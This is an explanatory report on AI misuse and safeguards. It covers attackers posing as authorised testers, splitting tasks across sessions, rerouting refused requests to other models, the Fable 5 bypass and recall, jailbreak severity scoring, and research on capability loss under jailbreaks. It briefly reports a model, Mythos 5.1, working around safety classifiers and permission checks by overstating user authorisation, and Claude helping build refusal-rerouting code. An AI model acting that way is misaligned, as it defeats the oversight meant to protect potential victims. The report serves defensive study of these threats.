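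When attackers achieved little, the reason was often their lack of skill or the target's defences. The bulk mailer's messages failed a standard authentication check throughout the recorded period, and Gmail eventually limited how many it would accept. Talos found that novices could get a model to build something that worked but struggled to improve it, while skilled attackers built sophisticated systems.

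Two attempts to break into web servers failed, but a safeguard stopped only one of them. The Brazilian tester asked a model to run an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) against a live website, and the model refused to do so without written authorisation. For the Chinese-speaking operator, a model adapted an exploit for the same kind of server software and tried it repeatedly. The server appeared to crash, but the operator never gained control of it.

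### Why the same request can be lawful or criminal

The models readily accept claims of permission because a model that refused all hacking work would be useless to the people who do it legitimately. Many companies pay outsiders to attack their systems, either under contract or through bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. Other people practise in capture-the-flag contests, where the targets are built to be hacked.

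One of the users Talos studied appeared to be an honest bug hunter. Their instructions to the model listed the systems they could and could not test, and rewards of $100 to $1,600. The model helped produce more than 40 findings. A criminal could write similar instructions. The Chinese-speaking operator repeatedly described their work as a capture-the-flag contest, although the targets appeared to be real services, including live surveillance cameras.

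Talos could not always tell who was honest, even with the full logs, and a model that reads one request at a time has far less evidence. The Brazilian tester kept test records and had a report attributed to a security company, which suggests paid consulting. But the tester also tried passwords on a shared server after acknowledging that it did not belong to the target.

A bare claim of permission is weak evidence, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to attack a website, and 950 have permission while 50 do not. If 90% of each group say they have permission, 855 honest users and 45 attackers make the claim, so attackers are still 5% of those claiming permission. If the provider instead demands proof, which 80% of the honest users and 2% of the attackers can supply, it would admit 760 honest users and one attacker, but it would also turn away 190 honest users.

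Splitting up the work removes much of the remaining evidence of intent. The Hephaestus toolkit divided its operations among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the whole objective. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* treats Hephaestus as the clearest example of this approach.

Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Talos, told Axios that he had hoped the models would provide more protection. But in an interview for IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, he found it hard to see how a provider could support legitimate security researchers while keeping criminals from doing the same work.

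In biology, even a truthful answer about intent may not reveal whether a request serves a harmful purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Anthropic argues that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated users, because a sophisticated user would make the work look beneficial.

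The report describes a scientist who used Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant application in about an hour. The proposed research concerned genes that help orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. Anthropic's classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone cannot allow the benefits of such research while preventing the harm, and that providers should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users they have checked.

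Anthropic has taken a similar approach to cybersecurity. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the company's most capable models block clearly prohibited requests such as ransomware development. Security professionals who need help with riskier dual-use work go through a verification programme.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

A much better organised attacker also got Claude's help by claiming to have permission. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September that year and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also built software that divided the attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude Code.

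The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a few of the intrusions succeeded. It does not attribute the failures to safeguards in its report, so they are not evidence that the safeguards stopped most of the attacks.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and using it to break in, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People chose the targets, decided when to move from scouting to attack, and approved what to steal. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. At its peak, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second.

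Anthropic eventually detected the operation from the sustained pattern of that activity, though no single request had revealed the operation's purpose. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

The bans came after the group had already broken into some of its targets and taken data. Anthropic also found signs that the attackers had given other teams continuing access to the targets' systems, which banning Claude accounts would not remove. The warnings to victims may have prevented more harm than the bans, although Anthropic gives no figures for either. Anthropic could not see whether the group continued with another company's model.

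Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so they had to check its results. These mistakes came from the limits of the model's capability in 2025 rather than from a safeguard.

By 2026, criminals with fewer resources were working in much the same way. In one theft that Anthropic investigated, AI agents did nearly all of the work. The attackers took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. These tokens let the holder into an account without a password.

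### Where safeguards stopped or slowed someone

Anthropic's 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company presents these as its most notable and novel cases, not as typical misuse. Safeguards clearly had an effect in several of them.

An Iranian attacker used free accounts to develop spyware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. It refused less consistently when the attacker spread the work over later, smaller sessions, and the attacker still obtained a program that recorded keystrokes and stole saved passwords.

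A refusal could also make an operation less harmful without ending it. A Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, which could have led the security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the operation used anonymous sources instead. In another case, Claude at first refused to produce a report on political "stability" for a user linked to the Chinese security services, but after further prompting named ten private citizens as targets for what the authorities call "control".

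Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests from a weapons group in Yemen that wanted guidance software for rockets and missiles. Other requests succeeded, and the group test-fired a guided rocket. Within hours, it asked Claude to help explain what had gone wrong, which suggests the test failed. Anthropic does not claim that its safeguards caused the failure. It banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that could run without Claude.

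The clearest evidence that a safeguard limited help comes from a researcher who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic attributes this choice of models to the biology classifiers on its stronger ones. It judges that the researcher got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model could have given. Anthropic is assessing its own safeguards, but the researcher's choice of models is at least consistent with its assessment.

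The same biology classifiers were less effective against a service that gave scientists covert access to American models. In May 2026 the classifiers blocked every request connected with a proposal to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. But the service's developers had already built a way to redirect requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and the virus research continued. Claude later helped write the code that redirected such requests, because the operator presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals.

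Access limits kept one attacker from reaching an unreleased Claude model. The attacker, a Russian-speaking criminal, attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes to the model. The attacker stole API keys, which let software use a model at the key owner's expense, from at least one other company, but those keys gave access only to models already on sale.

Anthropic also reports finding no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and credits their safeguards with greatly reducing harmful use. That may be right, but attackers may also have avoided detection or settled for a less guarded model that met their needs.

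OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another refusal that did not end an attacker's work. ChatGPT refused to help a user plan a covert operation against Japan's prime minister, and the user later returned with status reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) cites the company's report on a Chinese influence operator as evidence that threat actors do not always rely on one AI model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group, probably Russian, that returned after earlier action against it and used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video models.

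Google has also documented cases in which AI helped attackers. It found that a suspected China-linked group had used Gemini at several stages of an intrusion, from studying targets to taking data out. Another group told Gemini to act as a security expert and used it to look for flaws in devices. In *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, Larsen (2026) reports the first known case of a criminal attacking an undisclosed flaw with an exploit that Google's analysts believe AI helped develop. Google uses its findings on misuse to strengthen both its classifiers and Gemini.

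### What bans achieve

How much a ban prevents depends on when it comes. In June 2026, Anthropic banned a commercial surveillance developer whose system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf was still at the pilot stage. Anthropic found no evidence that the developer had carried out the later stages of its method, such as breaking into devices, against real targets.

A consultant used Claude for most of the engineering on a state surveillance system in Mali that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The ban stopped the consultant from doing further work with Claude, but the system was already finished and runs on local models, so it stayed in operation.

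Bans are also much less effective when users can easily get another account. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to write fake news. A French-speaking hacker used stolen API keys instead of opening accounts, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets in a month-long campaign against political organisations. Identity checks at sign-up do little against stolen keys, because the keys belong to legitimate customers who may have passed the check.

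Providers can share information to make it harder for banned users to move to another company. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its platform, and the tip led Anthropic to a Kenyan operation that was using Claude to produce political posts in batches of 50. Anthropic removed the account. This does not help when a user moves to a model that runs on their own computer, where no provider can monitor or ban them.

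### The people who leave no record

Provider reports cover only the misuse the provider detected, and usually only the part it could describe in detail. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough information to classify the users' techniques, so the sample does not represent all attackers, or even all banned ones.

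Within that sample, the share of users Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more serious work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The rating measures how concerning a case is, including how much the model contributed, and does not estimate how likely an attack was to succeed.

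Most of the banned users wanted help preparing attacks. About 67% used Claude to develop malware, while 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. A provider that relies on signs of a real victim will therefore often act late, as the model did with the DDoS operator.

Neither the recovered logs nor the providers' reports include people who gave up after the first refusal. This could make safeguards look much weaker than they are. Suppose 1,000 people ask for harmful help and 900 of them stop when the model refuses. The other 100 persist, and 90 of them succeed. A researcher who studied only the persistent group would find that safeguards failed 90% of the time, although they had stopped 910 of the 1,000 people.

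The opposite error is also possible. The 900 people who left may have got the same help from another model, in which case the first provider's refusals prevented very little harm. A provider could count the users who never repeated a refused request, but it could not tell from its own records which of them gave up and which, like the Spanish-speaking attacker, found a model that would do the work.

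## The Claude Fable 5 bypass and recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model usually answers instead. Three days after the release, the US government restricted Fable 5 because of a reported bypass, and Anthropic withdrew it from all users.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5 for members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. The two products are the clearest public example of a filter restricting access to a capability that a model already has.

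Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives test results for Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. Readers can compare these with the results for Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable 5's filter blocks a request.

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known software flaw from a short description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Find a new flaw that crashes a fully patched program | 80.0% | 61.5% |
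| Turn such a flaw into some control over the program's memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Build a working exploit from known crashes in the Firefox browser | 88.4% | 8.8% |

In Anthropic's own tests, the two models perform similarly at reproducing known flaws, but Mythos 5 is about ten times as likely to produce a working Firefox exploit. The UK AI Security Institute also found Mythos 5 better than GPT-5.5 at expert-level cybersecurity tasks, and saw it complete a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts.

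Fable 5's cybersecurity filter has the same two-stage design as Constitutional Classifiers++. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, the development of advanced AI, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model.

When Fable 5's filter blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Software that calls Fable 5 directly gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has turned on automatic fallback. After a fallback, the user can still get any help that Opus 4.8 is able to give and its safeguards allow. The filter is meant to withhold only the extra ability that Mythos 5 has over Opus 4.8.

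Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers were triggered consistently in all its cybersecurity tests. In one set of tasks, attacking part of the Chrome browser, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts. This took 27 turns on average, so the model had probably done some of the work by then. Nobody in these tests tried to evade the classifiers, so the conclusion applies only to users who don't try to evade them.

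Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that the new safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, including the many who never mention security or biology, so it does not show how often the filter interrupts a security engineer. It also does not separate attackers from honest users. If 50 of every 1,000 sessions triggered a fallback and one of the 1,000 was malicious, at least 49 of the 50 fallbacks would affect people who meant no harm.

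### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that it considers probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
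|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
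| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, repairing known flaws | Allow, though the margin blocks some by mistake |

A hypothetical example shows how the margin helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and harmful ones score at least 60. If the classifier blocks everything above 50, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 20 points can get a harmful request through by reducing its score from 60 to 40. If the classifier blocks everything above 30, harmful requests are still blocked because they still score at least 40. The jailbreak would let through requests that originally scored between 30 and 50, but those are harmless.

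Anthropic uses this idea to distinguish three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets into the safety margin, or sometimes into ambiguous territory, but does not reach clearly harmful behaviour. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific kind of harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of it. On June 30, Anthropic judged that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was minor.

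The categories are harder to apply than the invented scale suggests. Repairing a known flaw is benign, finding an easy flaw is low-risk, and finding one that no other model can find is high-risk. If a user submits code and asks for repairs, the right category depends on how hard the flaws are to find, which a classifier may be unable to judge until the model has found them.

### What testers had found before the release

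Anthropic expected Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it did not claim that the model was impossible to jailbreak. It published several partial bypasses on release day.

The UK AI Security Institute's testers found a jailbreak that worked on single questions about offensive hacking within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task as an agent, but they could not reliably get it to finish a long one. They were still testing when Fable 5 went on sale. The institute warned that the time taken was not a measure of the safeguards' strength, because its testers had also needed to adapt their methods to long agent tasks.

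Trajectory Labs, a private testing company, attacked Opus 4.8 protected by safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. It used a jailbreak to exploit a flaw in Firefox, and spent five days adapting the method to the launch version of the filter. It also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but those did not work on other tasks.

Anthropic's announcement also cited more than 1,000 hours of work in a public reward programme that had produced no universal jailbreak. Participants also attacked Opus 4.8 behind a similar filter, so this figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A private programme on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants in neither programme could automate attacks on a large scale or rewind a conversation after a block, and a real attacker might be able to do both.

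An automated attacker that could rewind conversations completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7. These results show a large improvement over Anthropic's earlier filters, but they are weaker evidence about long attacks because most of the tasks were simple.

### From the release to the recall

*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government several times about the planned release and the government did not object. On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon gave administration officials a report by its researchers on a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter himself. At least five other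 companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ on whether the government's order was a last resort or left Anthropic very little chance to respond. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or take the model down. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models, and cited a national security threat without explaining it.

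The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to bar every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Nolan describes this as the first time the government had used such controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

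The order did not cover US citizens, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. An identity check at sign-up might have let Anthropic keep serving some customers.

On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, nearly three weeks after the shutdown.

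### How serious the bypass was

The government has not published a technical case for the order. Its public reasons come from Sacks and from unnamed officials, who said Amazon's researchers had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. Officials also complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic. In their view, the company had dismissed the finding as an isolated case when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

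Nolan cites a report by the news outlet Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that some officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks. Without more evidence, the claim adds little to the government's case.

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, has explained even less. Its spokesman said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks, and the company did not confirm to the Washington Examiner that it had tested the model (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. If so, Amazon did not act entirely on its own initiative.

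Anthropic defends itself by comparing Fable 5 with other models. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how a flaw could be exploited. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. It also tested eight models on the exploit, and all of them reproduced it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic had described only the discovery of minor, previously known flaws. It first mentioned the exploit on June 30.

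Katie Moussouris, a security company founder and Commerce Department adviser, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request and gave her view in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it. The researchers then took several more steps by hand to produce scripts that tested the repairs.

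Moussouris regards this as everyday defensive work and denies that it was a bypass. She argued that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing software. Her account supports Anthropic's on the most important point, that the flaws were already known or planted. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, though she told The Atlantic that it was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

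About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports their argument that other models could review code in much the same way. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper, so their letter is better evidence of how defenders use AI than of what Amazon found. The best reason for concern about the technique, also given by Kahn, is that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to find flaws in other people's software.

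The comparison with weaker models shows that Amazon's demonstration gave an attacker nothing new, but it leaves unsettled what the same technique would have produced on harder code. A test that every model passes cannot show how much more the strongest one could do. The known flaws were an especially easy test because public descriptions of them may have been in the models' training data.

Nobody has published a trial of the bypass on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. If it had worked on those, it would have unlocked behaviour that Anthropic classes as high-risk. The system card gives some reason to doubt that the extra danger would have been large, since Mythos 5's biggest lead over Opus 4.8 is in building exploits, and the Amazon work was mostly about finding flaws. But Mythos 5 was also clearly better at finding new flaws in patched programs, succeeding on 80.0% of targets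 compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8.

The government seems to have judged the risk by what the model could do without its safeguards. An official told Axios that other models were not the same kind of threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. This would explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted and so gained nothing from a bypass. Anthropic judged the risk by what the bypass had produced, and a narrow bypass is less alarming by that standard than it is to someone who expects it to widen.

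Politics may also have affected the decision. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed all lawful uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection. Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her had made matters worse. These accounts do not show how much weight officials gave to the technical finding.

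### What the repair fixed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

That figure measures how well the filter catches one known technique after Anthropic trained it on that behaviour. It gives almost no indication of how well the filter catches unreported techniques. OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.6 likewise stopped known attacks, but testers still found new ones.

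The new classifier appears to catch more than the exact wording Amazon used. Anthropic reports that it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, whereas a filter that recognised only one prompt would have had little effect on ordinary programmers. The classifier may therefore stop close variants of the technique, but the increase in flagged requests does not show that it would stop a different kind of attack.

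Anthropic published no figure for the increase in false positives, so outsiders cannot weigh the fix's benefit against the legitimate requests it wrongly flags. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that the change had sent more defensive work to a weaker model while attackers kept using other systems. Her earlier prediction was half right, since Anthropic did manage to block the reported technique but hindered defenders in doing so.

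Several other reassuring claims also rest mainly on Anthropic's word:

- Its own staff ran the comparison with weaker models. The open letter makes the result more plausible but does not reproduce the test.
- Anthropic stated on June 30 that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The institute's partial success before the release shows that testers had already made some progress towards one.
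- Anthropic wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view, and Anthropic published no test results with it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the email-security company Paubox. This confirms that the government accepted the repaired product, but not how strong it considered the safeguards. If the researchers did consider the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, their opinion also weakens the technical case for the recall.

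### After the return

Users soon complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, whose founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board. Anthropic has since revised the biology filter so that it triggers on far fewer harmless requests.

Anthropic later relaxed its rules on the kind of work that had led to the recall. It gave Claude Opus 5 the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, except that they permit some work on flaws in source code. Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them, so Anthropic can allow more of this work at less risk. The exception suggests that Anthropic still thinks much of the work Amazon's researchers obtained is acceptable.

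SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts alone within days of its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for researchers to submit suspected bypasses.

In a different kind of bypass, Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5, got around the controls itself. While monitoring its own use of the model, Anthropic found rare cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few related cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate aim.

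The recall also changed how companies deal with the government. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. The government required a preview of GPT-5.6 before OpenAI released it in July. Companies that expect a bypass report to lead to a recall have a reason not to report the next bypass, and Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government.

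### A scale for the severity of a bypass

During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high severity to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

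The level depends on scores for four criteria. The table applies these criteria to Amazon's finding, using the facts Anthropic and Moussouris have made public.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and at the top of the scale it speeds up experts | Zero, if weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or types of attack | Above zero, because it worked on more than one flaw |
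| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs little effort or skill with AI to turn the technique into an attack | Mixed: the request was simple, but people had to do several steps by hand |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | The full score, at least once the press had described it |

If g is the score for capability gain and b, e and d are the scores for the other three criteria, the draft rule is:

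total = g + b + e + d if g is above zero, and 0 if g is zero.

Amazon's finding is therefore rated CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence, no matter how broad the technique was or how easy it was to find. The rule makes sense for a well-known technique that gives an attacker nothing new.

The rule also makes the result very sensitive to the first score. If a reviewer gave the finding one point for capability gain, because the technique might reveal harder flaws in other code, the total would rise from zero to 1 + b + e + d, which includes the full score for discoverability. A one-point disagreement could therefore move the finding up by more than one level. The draft measures what a successful jailbreak gives an attacker, so the score depends on whether the reviewer tests only the published demonstration or the most the technique can achieve.

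Reviewers may raise the final level above the one set by the total, but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, because a technique exploits a basic ability of the model and will take a long time to fix. Moussouris described Amazon's technique in almost those terms, although she considered it harmless. If reviewers may also raise a finding whose scoring stopped at zero, they could use her argument against the recall to justify a higher rating.

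Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic says the jailbreak would have scored high then, because no other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today, because every scanner detects it. For the same reason, a bypass of one company's filter becomes less severe on this scale when other companies release equally capable models with weaker filters, even though an attacker can do just as much damage with it.

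For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using against power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. Anthropic published the scale as an early draft and invited criticism. The draft does not name an independent body to do the scoring. Its first criterion is also the argument Anthropic made in its defence on June 12, so a government that doubted the company's comparison then would have the same reason to doubt Anthropic's score.

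## What a model can still do once its safeguards are bypassed

A bypass is of little use to an attacker if it makes the model perform badly. Many jailbreaks disguise the request or surround it with other text, and a model may agree to help but then get the answer wrong. Evidence from 2025 suggested that this loss of performance, called the jailbreak tax, could be very large. Tests on newer models have found a much smaller loss, and almost none under the strongest known attack.

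### The tax as measured in 2025

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues introduced the term in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). The quality of a jailbroken answer to a dangerous question is hard to measure, because grading it takes an expert and outsiders rarely have an unguarded version of the model to compare it with. The researchers therefore made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past these refusals, and checked the answers against known solutions.

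Some jailbreaks barely reduced a model's performance, while others cut its accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, even though it had stopped refusing. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much performance the model lost, and larger models did not lose less than smaller ones. In a more realistic test, the researchers reworded maths problems to sound dangerous, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse them. Jailbreaks reduced accuracy by at most 26% in that test.

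These results were encouraging for defenders because someone who bypassed the safeguards might still get poor help from the model, and a novice might not notice which answers were wrong.

### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on newer models

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much capability five Claude models lost when jailbroken. The models ranged from Haiku 4.5, the weakest, to Opus 4.6. Most of the 28 jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked Anthropic's live safeguards.

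They used five sets of multiple-choice science questions. The questions are harmless, so the models also answer them without a jailbreak, which gives a baseline. For each combination of model, jailbreak and question set, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They report the loss as relative degradation:

relative degradation = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it)

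On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, Haiku 4.5 scored 64.6% without a jailbreak and averaged 39.1% with one, a relative degradation of 39.5% (1 − 39.1/64.6). Opus 4.6, at its longest thinking setting, fell from 92.4% to 87.3%, a relative degradation of only 5.5%. The table gives accuracy on all five question sets, with jailbroken scores averaged over the 28 jailbreaks.

| Question set | Haiku 4.5: normal → jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking: normal → jailbroken | Loss |
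|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 5.5% |
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2.3% |
| VCT (virology troubleshooting) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6.3% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 24.5% |
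| Average loss | | 33.1% | | 7.7% |

The models in between fit the trend. Their average losses, calculated from the published scores, were 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5, 12% for Opus 4.5 and 11% for Opus 4.6 without extended thinking. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored higher on every set than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker would therefore do better to jailbreak the strongest model than to use a weaker one with no safeguards.

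Multiple-choice scores understate the loss because guessing alone earns some credit, about 25% on GPQA, where each question has four options. If only accuracy above that level counts, Haiku 4.5 lost 64% of its performance on GPQA Diamond and Opus 4.6 lost 7.6%. This makes the difference between the two models even larger.

### Why stronger models lose less

Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 encode text in some way. To answer correctly, the model usually has to decode the question first, and stronger models are better at this. In transcripts from three models on GPQA Diamond, Zhu and colleagues found that successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not, so much of Haiku's drop in performance came from failing to read the question. The nine jailbreaks that did not mainly rely on codes reduced performance much less on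 every model stronger than Haiku.

Jailbreaks also lowered scores more on questions that require reasoning than on questions that require recall. Zhu and colleagues measured how much reasoning a question set needs by comparing each model's score when it answered immediately with its best score when it reasoned first. The difference was about one percentage point on WMDP Bio and 25 points on GPQA Diamond. On average across all the models, the jailbreaks lowered scores by 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. Processing the jailbreak may use capacity that the model needs for reasoning, and small errors may then build up from step to step, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

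Five question sets are too few to establish the pattern, and the length of the disguised text may explain part of it, since jailbreaks that added more text generally caused larger losses. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost by far the most on CloningScenarios, where the typical jailbreak added almost 16,000 tokens, compared with roughly 1,300 to 2,200 on the other sets. Without CloningScenarios, its average loss would have been 3.5%.

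### The loss under an attack that works

The average capability loss across 28 jailbreaks is a poor measure of the risk to a live product, because most of them no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. The loss caused by the few that still do matters most.

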